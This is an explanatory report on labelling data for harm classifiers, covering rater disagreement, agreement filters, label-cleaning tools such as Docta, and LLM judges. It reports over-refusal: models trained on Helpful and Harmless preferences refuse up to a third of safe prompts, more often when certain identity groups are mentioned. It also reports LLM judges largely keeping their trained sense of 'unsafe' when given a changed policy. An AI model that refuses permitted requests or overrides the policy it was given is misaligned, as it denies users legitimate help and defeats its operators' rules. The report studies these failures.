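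*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) sorts disputed tweets by why raters seemed to disagree. *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the counts for 2,570 tweets from the dataset. The largest category, with 1,063 tweets, covers sensitive topics on which raters' personal views seem to have affected their votes. Swearing accounts for 588, missing context for 334 and sarcasm for 162. Only 12, less than 0.5%, appeared to involve annotation errors.

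That last figure probably understates the errors. A reviewer can tell from a tweet that it is ambiguous, but not whether a particular rater misread it. The raters who rechecked their own work for Weber-Genzel and colleagues withdrew about 11% of their labels. Even so, the counts give builders little reason to treat most disputed tweets as mistakes.

Unanimity among a few raters is also weaker evidence of wide agreement than it seems. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 40% of a large pool considers coded insults harmful and that three random raters judge each one. All three will agree on about 28% (0.4³ + 0.6³) of the 200 coded insults. About 43 will pass the filter as harmless and about 13 as harmful, although they are all the same kind of post. With five raters per post, only about 18 will pass. Adding raters therefore makes a unanimity filter stricter, even on clear cases, because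 each additional rater might make a mistake.

### Training with and without disputed items

To find out which tweets make the best training data, Leonardelli and colleagues created sets of 900 tweets at each level of agreement. Each set had 300 tweets per topic, half of them offensive. They trained BERT on the sets separately and in combination, tested it on each topic and averaged the F1 scores.

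| Training tweets | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.746 |
| 4–1 | 900 | 0.734 |
| 3–2 | 900 | 0.639 |
| Unanimous and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.755 |
| Unanimous and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.723 |
| 4–1 and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.728 |
| All three | 2,700 | 0.745 |

Training on the 900 unanimous tweets worked as well as training on all 2,700. Adding tweets on which raters split 3–2 lowered the score in every combination, and training on those tweets alone did worse than training on an older, general dataset of abusive tweets, which scored 0.667. When the team trained on two topics and tested on the third, adding the 3–2 tweets to the other two agreement levels also lowered F1, from 0.732 to 0.722.

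Yet the 3–2 labels contained information. When the researchers replaced those labels with random ones, F1 for the 3–2 set fell from 0.639 to 0.505, about chance level. Randomising the same labels within the full set lowered its F1 from 0.745 to 0.719. The narrow majorities evidently reflected something in the tweets that the classifier could learn, which would be lost if close votes were settled at random.

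The results for disputed *test* tweets are less clear, and the differences are small. A classifier trained on the 1,800 unanimous and 4–1 tweets scored 0.574 on 3–2 test tweets, compared with 0.567 for one trained on 3–2 tweets. Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that high-agreement data work better even for hard cases. But the first classifier had twice as much training data. A classifier trained only on unanimous tweets, with the same amount of data as the 3–2 classifier, scored 0.552.

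The experiment also did not test the effect of training on the lower share of harmful items that a unanimity filter would leave, because the team made every training set half offensive.

BERT is old and small, and newer models seem to make better use of disputed items. Lu and colleagues trained two larger language models on 1,800 tweets from each agreement level of the same dataset. They tested both on the dataset's test split, where about a third of tweets are offensive.

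| Training tweets | Llama 3 8B, accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 69.8% |
| Unanimous | 75.8% | 80.2% |
| 4–1 | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| 3–2 | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| Unanimous and 4–1 | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| Unanimous and 3–2 | 79.3% | 82.2% |
| 4–1 and 3–2 | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| All three | 84.2% | 83.9% |

Adding the 3–2 tweets to the other two levels had lowered BERT's score, but here it raised accuracy from 80.3% to 84.2% for Llama and from 82.3% to 83.9% for Qwen. Some of that gain probably comes from having 50% more training data. But among the equally sized sets that combine two levels, the one without any unanimous tweets was clearly the best for Llama and only slightly worse than the others for Qwen. Adding the 3–2 tweets also improved accuracy on the easy test tweets, those with unanimous labels, from 93.3% to 96.0% for Llama and from 95.4% to 95.8% for Qwen.

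Training on any single level did little to improve Llama's accuracy on a different dataset, a collection of implicit hate speech. Its accuracy was 58.9% before training and between 59.1% and 59.4% afterwards.

Evidence from guard models indirectly supports the same conclusion. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel borderline prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.55). Training on the same prompts with their combined labels instead of the original ones raised average F1 on other test sets from 0.800 to 0.811. Careful labels for hard prompts therefore helped, but the experiment didn't test leaving those prompts out.

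In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared keeping and dropping disputed items, though for training chatbots rather than classifiers. They collected ratings of chatbot replies from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained seven models on differently processed versions of the ratings. A measure of toxic output fell by 0.039 when they kept only the replies on which all raters agreed, by 0.158 when they used majority votes, and by 0.242 when they kept every rating.

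The filtered set was probably much smaller, which could account for a large part of that gap. Raters gave differing scores to about 85% of the replies, partly because they used a five-point scale on which "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as a disagreement. A model can also produce less toxic output without matching any particular policy better. The result is mainly a warning that requiring full agreement on a fine-grained scale can leave very little to train on.

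### Scores on agreed and disputed items

Agreement filters have a more consistent effect on test scores. In the 2020 OffensEval competition, most classifiers scored above 0.90 on English tweets, while Leonardelli and colleagues were getting 0.75 on their own data. They suspected that the competition's test set had few hard cases, so they had five new raters judge each of 1,173 tweets from it, about 30% of the set.

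The raters were unanimous on 76% of the tweets and split 3–2 on only 10%. Their majority label differed from the official one on 75 tweets, and half of those were 3–2 splits. The researchers then rescored 81 of the 85 competition entries, leaving out the weakest. Average F1 was 0.915 on unanimous tweets, 0.817 on 4–1 splits and 0.656 on 3–2 splits.

Leonardelli and colleagues estimated that their own 400,000 tweets had a similar mix of easy and hard cases, with raters splitting 3–2 on 12%, and suggest that this may be normal for Twitter. The shortage of hard cases therefore doesn't show that the organisers filtered them out. But if they had tested only on unanimous tweets, the average score would have risen to 0.915 without any improvement in the classifiers.

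Newer language models have the same difficulty. Lu and colleagues gave 12 of them the tweets without training examples, and GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.85 on unanimous tweets to 0.57 on 3–2 splits. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) reports the same decline for several other models on the same data. The 12 models also tended to flag disputed tweets as offensive. When raters had voted 3–2 for "not offensive", the models agreed with the majority only 46% of the time on average.

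In Bazaid and Zubiaga's tests from November 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller Arabic models were wrong on 30 to 45% of disputed comments and 9 to 23% of unanimous ones. When only one of three raters had called a comment sexist, GPT-5.6 Terra called it sexist more than half the time, whereas the smaller models most often erred by missing comments that two of the three had called sexist. A test set without disputed comments would leave out the cases on which each model is weakest, along with much of the evidence that the models differ in what they count as sexist.

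People also find these texts hard, so low scores don't necessarily reflect a fault in the models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared 13 language models with one human rater at a time, and excluded that rater's labels when deciding which texts were ambiguous. In the studies where human raters agreed reasonably well overall, the models matched that rater's labels on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed with one another more on texts on which people disagreed.

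The Learning with Disagreements competition avoids the problem by keeping disputed items and scoring how well a system predicts the raters' votes. Its 2023 edition covered hate speech, misogyny and offensive language, and included Leonardelli and colleagues' tweet dataset. The 2025 edition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference, and had no dataset about harm. Systems that learned from individual raters' past votes did best, but the competition didn't compare them with systems trained on filtered data.

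### A higher score and the written policy

The 1,000-post dataset shows how a classifier can get a perfect score and still miss most of the harm. Suppose the builder drops every post on which the five raters disagree. This removes all 200 coded insults and leaves 100 open insults and 700 ordinary posts, so the prevalence of harm is 12.5%. A classifier trained on these 800 posts could easily learn to separate open insults from everything else. If the builder filters the test set the same way, the classifier will have an F1 of 1.0.

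Coded insults will still appear once the classifier is in use, and it will probably let them through because their wording looks innocent. If the people who wrote the policy meant to ban coded insults, the classifier catches only a third of the harmful posts and its true F1 is 0.5, but if they meant to allow them, its true F1 is 1.0. The filtered test gives a perfect score in both cases because it contains no coded insults.

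Dropping the coded insults still has one advantage over majority vote. Majority vote would give the classifier 200 coded insults labelled harmless, even though the policy leaves open whether they are. The filtered data contain no coded insults, so if the builder later adds properly labelled ones, there will be no earlier labels that could conflict with them.

A builder who wants clean training labels can drop disputed posts from the training set but keep them in the test set, with a separate score for each level of agreement among raters. Leonardelli and colleagues recommend including more disputed cases in test sets than would occur naturally.

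### Dropping posts before or after screening raters

The results of an agreement filter can also depend on when the builder screens the raters. Suppose the builder of the 1,000-post dataset uses both a unanimity filter and the earlier rule that raters must match the majority on at least 85% of posts.

If the builder drops disputed posts first, this removes the coded insults. All five raters agree on the remaining 800 posts, so everyone passes the screening. If the builder screens raters first, A and B fail, as before. The unanimity filter then drops nothing, and the coded insults stay in the dataset, labeled harmless.

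| Order | Raters left | Posts left | Coded insults | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop posts, then screen raters | 5 | 800 | none left | 12.5% |
| Screen raters, then drop posts | 3 | 1,000 | 200, all harmless | 10% |

Both versions have perfect agreement, with an alpha of 1.0. In either case, the builder could truthfully report having "removed unreliable raters and disputed items". But only a classifier trained on the second version learns that coded insults are acceptable.

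Screening with gold questions, as Leonardelli and colleagues did, makes this less likely. If the gold questions include only open insults and ordinary posts, A and B answer them all correctly, and the order no longer matters. But if the experts who choose the gold questions all share C's view, they may include some coded insults with "harmless" as the correct answer. If coded insults were as common among the gold questions as in the dataset, A and B would score 80%, enough to pass a 70% rule but not an 85% one. Under Leonardelli and colleagues' other rule, each wrong answer to a gold question cancels the rater's votes on the whole group of posts around it, so A and B would still lose about a fifth of their work.

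## Correcting labels automatically

An agreement filter needs several votes per item, but many published datasets give only one label for each. Label-cleaning software needs only the text and that label. It looks for labels that seem out of place and deletes or reverses them, so it can change which texts in a dataset count as harmful without removing any of them.

The main attraction of automatic correction is its low cost. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* that Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, spent about two million dollars to collect ten judgments on each of roughly two million online comments. Few builders could afford to repeat that work to find mistakes.

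But the software has no access to the true labels. It can only find labels that don't fit the rest of the data, and the raters who gave those labels wouldn't always withdraw them.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely used method. The builder divides the dataset into parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels of the remaining part. Repeating this for every part gives each item a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on that item.

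The method then sets a threshold for each class. For "harmless", it takes the posts labelled harmless and averages the probabilities the model gives that they are harmless. If that average is 0.90, a post labelled harmful becomes suspect when the model gives it a 0.95 probability of being harmless, but not at 0.85. The threshold rises if the model is overconfident about a class, which keeps the method from wrongly flagging many correct labels. The builder removes the suspect items and gives extra weight to the remaining items in the classes that lost the most.

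Northcutt and colleagues assume that every item has one true label, and that the chance of a mistake depends only on that label, not the text. Their results show how the first assumption can fail. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were wrongly labelled "projectile". But a missile is a projectile, so the problem is overlapping categories rather than careless labelling.

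### How Docta finds suspect labels

Zhu and colleagues built Docta, a tool for safety data. It relies on the same two assumptions but doesn't require training a classifier. An existing language model first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar wording or meaning. For each text, Docta then finds the nearest neighbours, the texts with the most similar embeddings, and counts their labels.

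Docta next estimates how often labels are wrong. It does this with a noise transition matrix, a table of the chances that an item of each true class carries each label. With two classes there are three unknowns: the share p of posts that are truly harmful, the chance a that a truly harmful post is labelled harmful, and the chance b that a truly harmless post is labelled harmful. If a post and its two nearest neighbours always share one true label, and mistakes are independent, then

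- the share of posts labelled harmful is pa + (1 − p)b
- the share of posts labelled harmful along with their nearest neighbour is pa² + (1 − p)b²
- the share labelled harmful along with both neighbours is pa³ + (1 − p)b³

Docta can count all three shares in the data and solve for p, a and b. If labels were perfect, a would be 1, b would be 0, and the three shares would be equal.

Docta scores each label to find the ones that are wrong. Suppose a post labelled harmful has ten neighbours, two labelled harmful and eight labelled harmless. The two labels' shares form the vector (0.2, 0.8), whose length is √(0.2² + 0.8²), or 0.825. A label's score is its share divided by that length, so "harmful" scores 0.2/0.825 = 0.24 and "harmless" scores 0.8/0.825 = 0.97. The post's label, "harmful", has the lower score, so it is suspect.

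Bayes' rule sets the cut-off:

P(truly harmful | labelled harmful) = a × p / P(labelled harmful)

If this comes to 0.9, Docta treats the lowest-scoring 10% of the "harmful" labels as errors and reverses them. It does the same for the "harmless" labels.

### Finding errors where there are none

In the version of the invented dataset where three raters from a large pool judge each post, majority vote labels about 70 of the 200 coded insults harmful and the rest harmless. The disagreement is real and nobody has made a mistake, because the labels depend on who happened to judge each post.

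Suppose the embeddings group the coded insults together. The three shares are then about 0.170, 0.125 and 0.109, and the solution is p = 0.16, a = 0.88 and b = 0.035. Docta would conclude that raters miss 12% of truly harmful posts. The cut-off is 0.88 × 0.16 / 0.17, or 0.83, so Docta would reverse 17% of the 170 "harmful" labels, about 30. The same calculation for the 830 "harmless" labels gives about 20. All 50 reversed labels would be on coded insults, since only their neighbours have mixed labels. About 60 coded insults would then be labelled harmful and 140 harmless, which is as arbitrary as before.

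Confident learning could do better here if the model recognises coded insults. The model would then give each one a probability of about 0.65 of being harmless, well below the threshold of about 0.95, so confident learning would flag none of their labels as suspect. If the model can't tell coded insults from ordinary posts, confident learning would flag roughly half of the 70 "harmful" labels.

### When similar texts need different labels

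The assumption that similar texts share one true label is reasonable for many subjects but weaker for harm, which can depend on who is speaking and why. A news report that quotes a threat resembles the threat. Someone who has reclaimed a slur may use it in much the same sentence as someone who means it as abuse. A coded insult may have an embedding close to those of innocent posts that use the same word, and the labels on those posts will then outvote the label of a rater who correctly marks the insult harmful. Small changes in wording can also reverse a text's meaning, as in "you can legally do this" and "you cannot legally do this".

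An earlier filter can make these mistakes more likely. In the example of a slur that appeared in 1,000 texts, 600 of the uses were harmless, and a word filter removed 500 of those. Before the filter, a harmless quotation would typically have had six harmless neighbours out of ten, and its label would have scored 0.83. Afterwards, it would have two out of ten and score 0.24. The rater's label is still correct, but its low score makes it look like an error.

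Docta also can't detect an error that raters make consistently. If all the raters misread the policy in the same way, each wrong label has neighbours with the same wrong label, so it gets a high score.

### What Docta changed

Zhu and colleagues applied Docta to 11 datasets and changed an average of 6.16% of the labels, with individual datasets ranging from 2.22% to 15.11%. Seven of the datasets use the same comments from the Jigsaw-funded Civil Comments collection, labelled for toxicity, insults, threats and other attributes. The other four contain conversations with chatbots.

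Some of the corrections are clearly right. In BeaverTails, a user asks how to hack Amazon for free books and the assistant replies that there is no legal way to do so. Docta changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". In another dataset, an assistant explains how to drug someone at a bar, and Docta changed the label from "harmless" to "harmful".

Other corrections are judgement calls about what counts as unsafe. Docta changed a reply about lock-picking tools from safe to unsafe, but changed instructions for siphoning petrol from unsafe to safe. Either label is defensible for either reply, but it is hard to find a policy that would allow the petrol reply and not the lock-picking one. Docta also seems to have made a mistake in changing a reply from unsafe to safe when it suggests ways vaccines might cause autism, then ends by admitting there is no proof.

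To check the changes to toxicity labels, in-house reviewers judged 1,000 comments that Docta had relabelled.

| Docta's change | Comments | Reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic to toxic | 903 | 342 (38%) |
| Toxic to non-toxic | 97 | 73 (75%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 415 (42%) |

The reviewers judged that Docta replaced more correct labels than wrong ones. If the sample is typical, its changes also raised the share of comments labelled toxic from about 14% to about 18%, an increase of more than a quarter under the same written policy.

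Zhu and colleagues emphasise a different figure, a "hit rate" of 68.71%. The reviewers also judged 1,000 comments that Docta had not flagged and rejected 189 of their labels, so Docta had flagged 415 of the 604 labels they rejected in total. But flagged comments made up half of this sample, compared with under 5% of the full dataset. If the reviewers rejected flagged and unflagged labels at the same rates across the full dataset, Docta would catch only about a tenth of the labels they rejected.

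The reviewers rejected 19% of ordinary labels, which suggests that they had a different threshold from the original raters. Each original label came from about ten people, and Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of them said so. A comment with two votes out of ten was therefore "non-toxic", and a reviewer who called it toxic might just have agreed with those two raters.

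These figures don't show how many of Docta's changes corrected errors and how many overrode a legitimate view. Reviewers did not support 58% of the changes in the toxicity sample, and these could be disagreements or mistakes by the software. The other 42% may also include disagreements, because nobody asked the original raters whether they would withdraw their votes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a related finding from two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot replies. More than 30% of examples had some disagreement, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

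A second check was far more favourable. A person judged 200 items from each of three datasets, and the accuracy of the toxicity labels rose from 91.0% to 95.3% after cleaning. Docta would have changed only about ten labels in a sample of that size, so nearly all of them must have been right, compared with four in ten in the larger check. This may be because the person read explanations from ChatGPT before deciding, which may have pulled the judgments toward what a language model finds harmful.

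### Testing a classifier on cleaned labels

Zhu and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 separately on the original and the cleaned labels. They tested each model on data prepared in the same way as its training data, then on only the items whose original and cleaned labels agreed. Each cell below gives the score for the model trained on original labels, followed by the score for the model trained on cleaned labels. Scores are F1 for the two comment datasets and accuracy for the others, both out of 100.

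| Dataset | Labels changed | BERT, matching test set | BERT, agreed items | GPT-2, matching test set | GPT-2, agreed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, toxicity | 4.82% | 69.8, 73.5 | 72.5, 74.3 | 66.0, 71.8 | 68.1, 73.7 |
| Comments, obscenity | 2.22% | 53.2, 50.9 | 54.4, 55.5 | 51.5, 50.6 | 52.6, 55.8 |
| BeaverTails | 6.96% | 88.4, 92.1 | 91.6, 92.1 | 86.2, 91.5 | 90.3, 91.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 4.46% | 86.0, 91.4 | 90.2, 91.3 | 88.4, 92.4 | 91.6, 92.4 |
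| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.36% | 79.3, 82.1 | 82.1, 82.9 | 81.5, 83.2 | 84.3, 84.4 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.11% | 49.7, 68.8 | 48.0, 63.2 | 50.3, 65.8 | 52.2, 61.5 |

When each model's test set was labeled the same way as its training set, the cleaned labels gave higher scores on every dataset except obscenity. But this means the two models were scored against different labels. If Docta relabels every quotation of a slur as harmful in both the training and test data, a classifier that wrongly flags all quotations will score higher for doing so.

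On the agreed items, which give both models the same test, the average gain across BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and Red-Team falls from about 4 points to less than 1. This comparison still doesn't show whether Docta's changes were right, because it leaves out every item Docta changed. It works like an agreement filter in which the two "raters" are the original label and the neighbours, and it removes the unusual texts on which a cleaned classifier is most likely to fail.

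The fairest test used the 2,000 comments that the in-house reviewers had judged. F1 for toxicity rose from 47.3 to 53.9 for BERT and from 41.3 to 55.2 for GPT-2. This is evidence that cleaning can help, even though the reviewers rejected many of the changes. However, F1 ignores the harmless comments a model correctly leaves alone, and harmless comments outnumber toxic ones. A model can raise its F1 by flagging more comments, which catches more toxic ones but also produces more false alarms. The scores don't show how much of the gain came about that way.

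### How "less harmful" became "harmless"

Docta changed the most labels in Anthropic's Harmless data, where most of the noise came from converting the original raters' comparisons into labels. The raters had chosen the less harmful conversation in each pair. Zhu and colleagues separated the pairs and labelled the chosen conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful". One conversation was therefore mislabelled whenever both contained dangerous advice or both were innocent.

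Most pairs also differ only in the assistant's last reply, so a conversation's nearest neighbour will often be the other conversation in its pair, which has the opposite label. Docta estimated that truly harmful and truly harmless conversations had the same chance, about 50%, of being labelled harmful. By that estimate, the labels were no better than chance, which fits BERT's accuracy of 49.7%.

When the researchers kept the pairs together and asked which conversation was more harmful, Docta flagged only 5.4% of the pairs. Much of the apparent error had come from treating judgments about which conversation was more harmful as judgments about whether each one was harmful. Cleaning raised the accuracy of Llama 2, a larger language model, from 63.7% to 70.3% on matching test sets and from 70.2% to 72.2% on agreed pairs.

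The Red-Team data has a similar problem. People had scored whole conversations for harm, and Zhu and colleagues gave each exchange the label of the conversation it came from. In one exchange, a user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help. The exchange was labelled harmful, presumably because of what came later in the conversation, and Docta changed the label to harmless. The correction is sensible, but the researchers' own labelling method had introduced the error.

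### An audit of the Helpful and Harmless data

The Harmless conversations are part of a larger collection, Helpful and Harmless, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2024) read a sample of it for *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies and then to identify the more harmful of two replies. It left harm undefined to get a wider range of conversations. Some workers asked about violent crimes, and one asked what the chatbot would spell in alphabet soup.

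The auditors first read 400 conversations to develop categories, then labelled about 4,200, a tenth of those that workers had preferred as less harmful.

| Category | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | The assistant refuses for safety reasons or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | The assistant fails to understand, repeats the question or produces nonsense | 44.5% |
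| Harmful | The assistant gives the harmful help or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

If half of the separated conversations are labelled "harmless" and 43.7% of those are harmful, about 22% of all the labels are wrong for this reason alone. Docta changed 15% of the labels. It probably missed many errors because harmful replies labelled "harmless" are common enough to be one another's neighbours.

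Only one person labelled each conversation, so the shares depend on the auditors' own thresholds. When the auditors labelled 400 conversations a second time, the two labels matched on about 70% of them (kappa = 0.50). The overall shares hardly moved, because changes in one direction largely cancelled changes in the other. In one case, an assistant said it would prefer the Black Lives Matter movement to be less confrontational, which one auditor called harmful and another called acceptable.

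Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small language models on the preferences. They trained one version of each model on only the helpful conversations, one on the full dataset, and one on a copy without prompts that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the models on 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones.

| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
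|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 | No identity terms | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia | No identity terms | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT | No identity terms | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Training on the full dataset made all three models refuse many harmful requests, but also many harmless ones. The auditors detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the replies they counted as refusals were expressions of confusion. That fits the harmless part of the training data, where nearly half of the preferred replies the auditors read failed to answer.

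The refusals also varied by identity group. Another test put each identity term into the same safe questions. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% for "older" and 30% for "young". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part of the data, where people were trying to provoke the chatbot, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpful part. Removing prompts with identity terms reduced refusals for almost every group, which suggests that the model had learned to treat the mention of some groups as a sign of harm. Correcting individual labels wouldn't necessarily fix this, because those groups could still appear mostly in hostile conversations even if the preference in each pair were right.

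### Asking raters to review their own labels

The most direct way to find out whether a label is an error is to ask the person who gave it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives the example of two raters who disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. If each stands by their original label on review, they have different thresholds and neither has made an error. The raters also disagree about "Whatever you say, boss." Both believe that sarcasm is offensive, but one tends to miss it and rejects their own "not offensive" label on review.

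Weber-Genzel and colleagues also show how much the choice of reviewer matters. Their four raters gave 500 items a total of 878 distinct labels, since an item could have more than one. After the raters reviewed their own labels, 749 remained. When the researchers instead kept a label only if most of the other raters accepted a reason for it, 642 remained. Alpha was 0.69 after this peer review, compared with 0.50 after self-review. Some of that difference comes from deleting judgments that the raters themselves still considered valid, so it does not all reflect better quality.

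The team also tested whether software could find the labels that raters had withdrawn. One method, Datamaps, trains a classifier on the labels and flags those to which the classifier gives a low probability throughout training. This is similar to confident learning. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspect.

| Method | Withdrawn labels among the 100 most suspect |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
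| Datamaps | 24 |
| GPT-4, shown the raters' explanations | 46 |
| The other raters' judgments | 47 |

Deleting the 100 labels that Datamaps ranked most likely to be wrong would have removed 76 that their raters stood by. GPT-4 did about as well as the other raters, but it had an advantage over Datamaps because it could read the explanations. Datamaps was much more useful in combination with votes. Ranking labels by how few raters had chosen them, and using Datamaps only to break ties, gave a slightly better overall ranking than peer judgments did. The researchers tested neither Docta nor confident learning itself, and the task was language inference, so the figures may not carry over to harm.

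Self-review has its own biases. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), people reviewed error marks on translations and changed their own marks less than other people's. They may have been right the first time, or reluctant to admit a mistake. They also tended to add marks for errors they had missed before. If raters of harmful content behave the same way, a second review will broaden what counts as harm in practice more often than it narrows it.

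A review can also replace the definition of harm while appearing to correct mistakes. For *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), three people relabelled an existing hate-speech dataset using the United Nations definition and discussed each dispute until they agreed. The paper acknowledges that datasets define hate speech differently, so some of the "errors" may have been correct under the original guidelines. The discussion also left no record of cases the reviewers still had doubts about.

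Time is the main obstacle to self-review. In the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, each rater spent about 26 hours labelling the 500 items and another 15 reviewing them. A builder could save time by having software choose the suspect labels and sending only those back to the original raters. In the toxicity check, reviewers rejected 42% of the labels Docta had flagged and 19% of those it hadn't, so a reviewer would find errors about twice as fast by starting with the flagged ones. The builder would have to plan for this before labelling begins, by recording who gave each label and arranging for those people to come back.

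## Having a language model assign the labels

Unlike label-cleaning software, which can only compare labels with other labels, a large language model can read the text and the written policy and assign its own label. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. Builders of safety data use LLM judges to assign labels in place of people, to remove items whose labels look wrong, and to choose which human labels to recheck. But a judge's training already shapes what it labels as harmful, and the policy in its prompt doesn't always override that.

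### Why builders use LLM judges

The main reasons to have a language model assign the labels are that it costs less and works faster than human annotators. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had several models judge 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. One run with Google's Gemini 3.5 cost between $26 and $49, or about one cent per post. The students who relabelled prompts for *Paved with True Intents* took a median of 57 seconds per prompt, though that included writing a sentence about what the user wanted.

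A judge can also take a long policy in its prompt. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and more than 26,000 in Meta's, which few raters could keep in mind. Given Bluesky's full policy, Gemini 3.5 scored an F1 of 0.60 against the researchers' own labels on a random sample of 1,000 posts, while Bluesky's moderation system scored 0.22. Both scores depend on only about 27 harmful posts (2.7% of the sample), but the gap between them is wide.

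Some datasets are too large for people to check. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a guard model trained on about 54 million examples, most of them from public datasets. Because many public labels are wrong, its builders had a language model classify items from those datasets and removed the ones where the language model's answer differed from the existing label. But the datasets follow different policies, so a label can be correct under its own dataset's policy and still differ from the language model's answer. The filter removes these correctly labeled items along with the mislabeled ones.

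### Two sources for the word "unsafe"

Before releasing a language model, developers train it to refuse some requests and answer others, which teaches it what kinds of text go with the word "unsafe". When a dataset builder later prompts the model to label text according to a policy, the policy's definition of "unsafe" may conflict with what the model learned in training.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, describe judging as two steps:

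verdict = g(h(x), s)

Here x is the text and s is the policy. In the first step, h, the judge identifies the text's subject and severity. In the second, g, it applies the policy to that assessment. The researchers suggest that safety training gives the judge a strong expectation that affects the second step. If a judge was trained to treat graphic sexual content as unsafe, a policy that permits it may hardly change the verdict.

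Ordinary tests can't show whether a judge model is following the policy it was given. Most policies match what the models learned in training, so a judge that ignored the policy would score about as well as one that followed it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the policy and see whether the verdicts change too.

### The steerability experiment

Alloula and colleagues used 13 language models as judges to label three datasets. Ten were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3. The other three were built for safety work: Llama Guard 4, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

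| Dataset | Contents | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| MultilingualPrompts | 779 prompts with chatbot replies, about half needing local knowledge | French, Arabic, Korean, Japanese |
| NovelPrompts | 194 prompts with replies, using slang or events from after July 2024 | English |
| Sorry-Bench (sample) | 1,000 unsafe prompts with replies | English |

The base policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. For most of these topics, neutral information is "low severity" and safe, while other content is "high severity" and unsafe. Human annotators had recorded topic and severity separately, so the researchers could work out the correct label under a changed policy without collecting new labels.

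They gave the judges five versions of the task:

- no policy
- the base policy
- variant A, under which anything about self-harm is safe and any sexual content is unsafe
- variant B, under which any mention of a listed topic is unsafe, even a question about where to find help with self-harm
- a control policy under which only ball sports are unsafe

Sorry-Bench uses other topics, so its variants A and B changed the rules for those instead.

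Steerability is the share of verdicts that change when the policy changes:

steerability = (items with a different verdict under the new policy) / (all items)

A judge could score well on this measure by changing verdicts that should have stayed the same, so the researchers also compared each verdict with the correct label under the new policy.

Removing the base policy changed the judges' accuracy by at most about 0.02. The judges may ignore policies, or this policy may match what they had already learned. Alloula and colleagues favour the second explanation because the leading AI companies' policies have a lot in common.

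With the variants, the judges changed an average of about 5% of their verdicts on MultilingualPrompts (about 39 of the 779 items), when more than 15% (at least 117) should have changed. Accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

The researchers then asked the judges to sort the same texts into classes "1" and "2", using the same boundary but never mentioning "safe" or "unsafe". Steerability more than doubled, though it still fell short of what the new policies required. The judges could evidently understand much of the changed policy, but applied it less often when the labels were "safe" and "unsafe".

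The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe items and the accuracy on unsafe items, so guessing scores 50%. The first number in each cell is for the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and the second is for "1" and "2".

| Texts judged | Base policy | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultilingualPrompts, prompts | 67.2, 68.1 | 57.5, 68.1 | 54.1, 55.9 |
| MultilingualPrompts, replies | 72.6, 70.8 | 68.9, 69.3 | 68.4, 49.4 |
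| NovelPrompts, prompts | 66.4, 67.5 | 62.5, 64.3 | 63.4, 62.9 |
| NovelPrompts, replies | 65.7, 63.8 | 66.8, 69.0 | 62.1, 69.4 |
| Sorry-Bench, replies | 78.2, 78.1 | 80.2, 82.7 | 73.2, 76.9 |

Neutral names improved accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons under variants A and B. In one of the other two, accuracy fell from 68.4% to the level of guessing, so a builder can't assume that a judge that changes more verdicts is changing the right ones. In two rows of the table, the judges were slightly more accurate under variant A than under the base policy, even with the usual names.

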